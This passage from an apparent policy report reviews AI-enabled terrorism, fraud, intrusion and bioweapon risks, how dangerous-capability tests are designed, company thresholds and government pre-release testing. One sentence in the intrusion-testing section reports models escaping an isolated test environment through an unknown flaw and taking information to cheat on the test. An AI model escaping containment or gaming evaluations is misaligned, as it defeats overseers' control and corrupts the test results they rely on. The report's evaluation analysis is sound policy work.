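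The paper also judged that AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025, which proved only narrowly correct. In a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets, according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026). A year later, models were completing whole simulated intrusions without human help.

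The UK Government's political forecast looks weaker. It expected risks to political systems to become as significant as digital ones as more people adopted AI, but most of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed reached few people. It also expected radicalisation to come from terrorists using AI, so it did not anticipate that an ordinary chatbot could radicalise a lonely user by repeatedly agreeing with their grievance. Its prediction that unforeseen threats would "almost certainly" emerge was so broad that it was very likely to come true.

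Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues wrote *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (2024) for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They looked for inflection points in three domains: malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. A CREST article describes inflection points as moments when risk may rise non-linearly because of a technical breakthrough, a change in regulation or a new use.

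For malicious code, the possible inflection points included AI that writes sophisticated malware autonomously, works in malicious teams or uses advanced programming tools. Attackers now have much of this. The espionage group that Anthropic investigated used agents to rebuild its malware automatically, and the NCSC has since seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It is less clear that the risk rose sharply at any one moment, because costs had been falling and models improving for some time.

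For radicalisation, the researchers watched for AI that was more persuasive, more socially aware and better at finding material to tailor its messages. Models have become more persuasive, but tailoring added little in the British political experiments, and there is no public evidence of a surge in recruitment.

The points for weapons and attack planning were better adaptation to context, links with specialised AI tools, and automated targeting. General chatbots already adapt their advice to context, as Boko Haram's use of them during operations shows. Specialised tools have also advanced. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. But that took experts, specially trained models and a laboratory, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

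The CETaS work also considered whether malicious actors were ready to adopt AI, which is harder to observe than what a model can do. Glazzard and colleagues, writing about propaganda and recruitment, quote CETaS as describing terrorist use up to 2024 as "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". Outsiders had seen the propaganda, which groups want people to see, but not the training that Boko Haram was already receiving.

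### Efficiency or transformation?

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard and colleagues conclude that AI mostly lets terrorists do the same things faster, rather than things "that they could not do yesterday". They argue that terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but seldom use advanced technology to attack. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, similarly writes that terrorists have been relatively slow to adopt AI and use it mostly to improve existing activities.

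Past false alarms support this caution. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack the United States with "a few key strokes on the computer". Yet Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. But that record comes mostly from a time when such an attack needed skilled hackers, and AI is now reducing that need.

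The same article cites the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists seemed not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviews contradict this, at least for Boko Haram, which found enough practical uses to set up specialist units.

Tech Against Terrorism's statements show how both sides can be partly right. In July 2025 its director, Adam Hadley, said terrorists were using AI to "accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities", according to ADF Magazine (2026). The organisation's later warnings that attackers really do use AI are consistent with this, because AI can pose a real threat by speeding up existing activities.

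Describing AI's help as "efficiency" can also make a large effect sound small. If an armed group launches 100 attacks a year and AI raises the number that succeed from 15 to 20, it carries out a third more successful attacks without having learned anything new. CSIS expects AI to make lower-level actors modestly more competent, and notes that this matters most where lone attackers are already a significant risk or a capable group already attacks often.

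A chatbot's help may give an individual a new ability even where it would only be a convenience for a group. Computer Weekly reports Hall's point that a chatbot could give technical advice that would otherwise have to come from a specialist contact. An established organisation probably has such contacts, while a teenager plotting alone may not. The public evidence suggests that, for terrorism as a whole, AI improves efficiency rather than adding new abilities, but it cannot rule out that a few isolated people have gained something they could not have got elsewhere.

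### Rare catastrophes or harms already occurring?

Glazzard and colleagues accept that governments should examine unlikely disasters, but object to concentrating on them because time spent on hypothetical AI-enabled terrorism is lost to other counterterrorism work. They think AI-assisted attacks by hostile states and criminal networks may be both more likely and more damaging. They also warn of an "availability cascade", in which people believe more strongly in a danger because everyone keeps discussing it. Their example is the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

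CSIS argues that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies sustained vigilance. It agrees that most terrorist groups have shown little interest in biological mass murder, partly because an epidemic could kill their own supporters. It worries more about cults and individuals who want to kill as many people as possible. Such people are rare, but a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

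Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the harm from an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. He assumed that AI would enable another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory, and could also help them plan an attack. Without further protection, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5 percent to nearly 10 percent.

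Those figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher death toll runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and the outside experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 8,000. The laboratory trial did not find the gain he assumed, at least with 2025 models. That gain falls at the very top of the trial's confidence interval.

Even so, the possible loss is too large to ignore. Righetti values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. If his estimate were a hundred times too high, the loss would still exceed the $893 million in AI-linked fraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Those fraud losses have already occurred, though, while his estimate depends on an ability that no trial has demonstrated.

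The next pound may achieve more against the smaller problem, so comparing totals does not settle how to spend a budget. The two kinds of work also do not always compete. A biologist who tests whether a model could help make a weapon would probably not otherwise investigate romance scams. The two compete mostly for money and ministers' attention. Work on harms that already have victims has at least one advantage there, because officials can measure whether the spending is working.

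## What would have to be tested in each domain, and is it?

Most published safety tests examine a model on its own, although the harm it does also depends on who uses it and what obstacles they face. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides tests into three layers. The capability layer covers what the model can produce. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the model, so these tests always need human participants. The systemic layer covers effects on institutions and society, which researchers study through pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts.

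For a romance scam, a capability test could grade the messages a model writes, and an interaction test could measure how many people come to trust the sender. At the systemic layer, researchers could study whether total losses rise or banks stop the payments.

### How many tests go beyond the model?

A Google DeepMind team collected every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) announced the results nine days later in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*. According to the description of their chart, 85.6 percent of the evaluations covered capability, 9.1 percent human interaction and 5.3 percent systemic impact. CREST reverses the last two figures. DeepMind changed the chart's colours on 1 November 2023, which may explain the difference. Either way, only about one evaluation in seven covered human interaction or systemic impact.

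The count includes tests for bias, misinformation and environmental damage, so it doesn't show what share of misuse tests involved people. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the review to 15 December 2023 in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, which covered more than 200 evaluations. Malicious use was among the areas with the fewest tests. The team found only four evaluations of audio and none of video, which left cloned voices and fake videos almost unexamined.

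Researchers have since run the laboratory trials, phishing experiments and long conversations that earlier sections describe, so the proportions have probably changed. But *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) still describes the available evaluations as insufficient, partly because common benchmarks may not measure what people think they measure.

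### Matching tests to domains

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment has to establish what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark covers what could go wrong and part of how often it would happen. It doesn't measure whether criminals would choose to use the model, which depends on things like cost and whether the model helps them avoid detection.

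The table sets out the test that would best measure uplift in five domains, along with the closest published work.

| Domain | Test needed | Closest published work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Complete operations against a defended network, with cost and time | AISI's simulated networks; the trial with 40 penetration testers | Defenders who respond; novice attackers |
| Fraud | Conversations over weeks, with victims' losses as the outcome | The one-week trust experiment with 22 people | Money at stake; practised scammers for comparison |
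| Radicalisation | Repeated contact over weeks, within ethical limits | ISD's ten-prompt conversations; the eight-week experiment on basic income | Evidence about people at risk |
| Attack planning | Plans that experts grade against plans made with search alone | GAO's expert checks; Tech Against Terrorism's search comparison | Both in one test |
| Biology | Hands-on laboratory work | The eight-week trial with 153 novices | Current models; trained users and groups |

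**Intrusion.** Tests of computer intrusion come closest to the real activity, but the missing defenders make a large difference. Suppose defenders have a 20 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An intrusion that takes 5.3 hours, like the fastest run in AISI's December test, would escape them about 31 percent of the time (0.8^5.3). One that takes half as long would escape 55 percent of the time. Speed also affects the price of each success:

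cost per successful attack = (cost of an attempt) ÷ (chance of success)

At $50 an attempt, the slower attack would cost about $160 per success and the faster one about $90. A test that measures only whether the model finished would give both the same score.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The trial with penetration testers included all three conditions. The agent alone scored higher than the average assisted tester but did not get into any internal machine. An intrusion test therefore has to record how far the attacker got as well as the total score.

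More realistic tests are more dangerous. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to leave their isolated test environment and took information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce real networks, and that testers need stronger containment.

**Fraud.** A test of fraud could easily reward the wrong skill, such as writing convincing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another organisation's count dropped suddenly that spring, when a service that gave away free web addresses shut down. So writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley, who argues that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most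 gullible people reply. For that kind of scam, a more convincing email could waste the scammer's time on people who are less gullible.

That argument applies less to tailored messages or to a romance scam, where the work comes after the first reply. A proper test of either would follow the conversation until the victim pays or breaks off contact. Researchers could give volunteers money and measure how much of it they hand over, since they can't take people's own savings. Banks could add evidence from real cases if they recorded whether the victim had been talking to an AI.

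**Radicalisation.** Researchers can't ethically try to make a volunteer more extreme. They can study persuasion on harmless subjects, as the basic income experiment did, or try to weaken extreme beliefs. The Christchurch Call Foundation's benchmark avoids the problem by having an AI system play the vulnerable user. This shows how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation but not how the conversation affects a person, so it is mainly a capability test. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* warned in 2023 that simulated participants were too new to support responsible decisions. Simulations have presumably improved, but researchers still have to check them against real people.

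A safer study of real people would recruit adults who already use companion chatbots and track their views for several months without trying to change them. It would need a plan for participants who seemed to be growing dangerous. It would also be hard to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in participants' lives.

**Attack planning.** Amazon's CBRN study had expert grading and a search-only group, and researchers could adapt that design to ordinary attacks. The obvious objection is that such a study would produce a collection of plausible attack plans.

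Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using safe substitute tasks, called proxies, and checking how well results on one task predict results on similar ones. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a passing mark, which is low because it can leave nearly three-quarters of the variation in results on the other task unexplained. Researchers can check a proxy only against tasks they are allowed to run, so applying its results to a real attack will always take some judgment.

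**Biology.** Biology has the best hands-on evidence, but that evidence is expensive to collect and soon goes out of date. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends saving rigorous, costly tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. Under that approach, a cheap benchmark would determine which models justify an eight-week trial, which works only if the benchmark rarely misses a dangerous model. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon's study went no further than written plans.

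### How a threshold works

Test results are more useful to a developer that has decided beforehand which result would require action. In CSIS's ladder comparison, the "gate" is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. A high gate means the harm is hard to cause, not that it would be especially bad.

Suppose an attack requires ten units of capability. A novice starts with two, and a specialist with a laboratory starts with seven. A model that adds three units brings the specialist to ten but the novice only to five. The model has crossed the threshold for the specialist but not for the novice, so a threshold that doesn't specify an actor is hard to apply.

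A company can't observe the gate directly in a test, so it has to choose a result that suggests the actor is getting close. It makes sense to set that result some way below the gate, because tests are imprecise and safeguards take time to add.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have commitments on weapons or cyberattacks, but they describe them differently. In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues quoted one pledge from each company:

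| Company | Harm in the pledge | What the company watches for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons | Whether models "significantly help" individuals deploy them |
| OpenAI | Biological threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices |
| Google | Cyberattacks | Assistance with attacks that are "high impact" |

OpenAI's wording includes a baseline, since "counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done otherwise. Google's phrase describes the size of the attack rather than the amount of help. Each is one example from a longer list. OpenAI, for instance, also rates cybersecurity.

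None of the three pledges concerns fraud, sexual abuse images or attacks with ordinary weapons. A threshold of this kind fits fraud poorly because fraudsters could already commit it before chatbots existed, so a model can't make it newly feasible for them. A useful threshold would have to concern scale, such as how cheaply a model lets one person hold a thousand conversations. CSIS allows for this by also counting a capability as significant if it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of a harm.

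### What governments test before release

Testing AI models before release is voluntary in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). The agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable testing, and that companies can withdraw at any time.

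A second American programme, created by the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only cyber capabilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

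*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were among the companies already submitting models for government review that month, and that the White House was pressing Meta to join.

On 3 August the White House said the framework under the order was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI, whose tests depend on companies' cooperation.

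Critics disagree about how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", while Third Way complains that companies are free to leave American testing. Outsiders can't check whether the framework's text lets companies refuse, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse even if it does.

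Britain tests a wider range of risks. Besides cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AISI has evaluated fraud and studies persuasion, emotional effects on users and the use of agents for high-stakes work such as transferring assets. It found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, so even a small effect could reach many people. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own AI Security Institute, according to LawAI (2026).

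### Should governments test for terrorism separately?

Tech Against Terrorism objects that the American programmes treat terrorism as if it were always a cyber, chemical or biological problem, although many terrorists use knives, guns, vehicles or explosives. A model could refuse every question about pathogens and still help someone plan a shooting. The organisation's own pilot found this kind of unevenness between subjects.

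There are good reasons to concentrate on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. A safety framework from the evaluation group METR (2025) singles out risks that could cascade, do damage out of proportion to the effort, or prove difficult to contain. It lists cyberattacks first. Unlike most shootings, an epidemic fits all three descriptions. Governments also have classified knowledge and secure laboratories that outside testers lack, so it makes sense for them to run the tests that nobody else can.

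Those reasons justify spending most of the money on cyber and biology, but not leaving out ordinary attacks. It costs little to test whether a model refuses to help with an ordinary attack. Tech Against Terrorism paid for its pilot itself, and a government could run a similar check before each release. Developers can also act on the result quickly, because they can often improve refusals without making the model less capable.

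### How much can testers publish?

A full report on a dangerous-capability test would include the questions, the model's best answers and where it helped most. Other researchers need these details to check the work, but an attacker could use them too. An attacker could even use a ranking of models by how often they comply with harmful requests to choose which to try first, though such a ranking also puts pressure on the developers of the worst-ranked models to improve them.

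Keeping the questions private also stops developers from tuning their models to them, but secrecy can hide mistakes. Two published accounts of the 2023 count swap 5.3 and 9.1 percent, which any reader can notice, but nobody outside government could catch a similar error in the classified cyber benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Using them would add time and cost, and officials would still make the final decision.

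Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to keep restricted archives where researchers register their plans for experiments with people before collecting data. Independent reviewers could check the methods, and auditors could later see whether the team had changed its analysis after looking at the results, without making the sensitive material public.

Testers can usually publish the number and background of participants, what the control group could use, whether safeguards were on, and the success rates with their uncertainty. They can usually withhold the tasks and answers without making those figures meaningless. Deciding whether to publish which step the model helped with is harder, because defenders would learn which barrier to strengthen and attackers would learn where a model is most useful.

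The rules for choosing which models to test are much less sensitive. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the American benchmarks classified but publishing a computing or capability cut-off, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would require more transparency and independent audits. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records about the framework. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.
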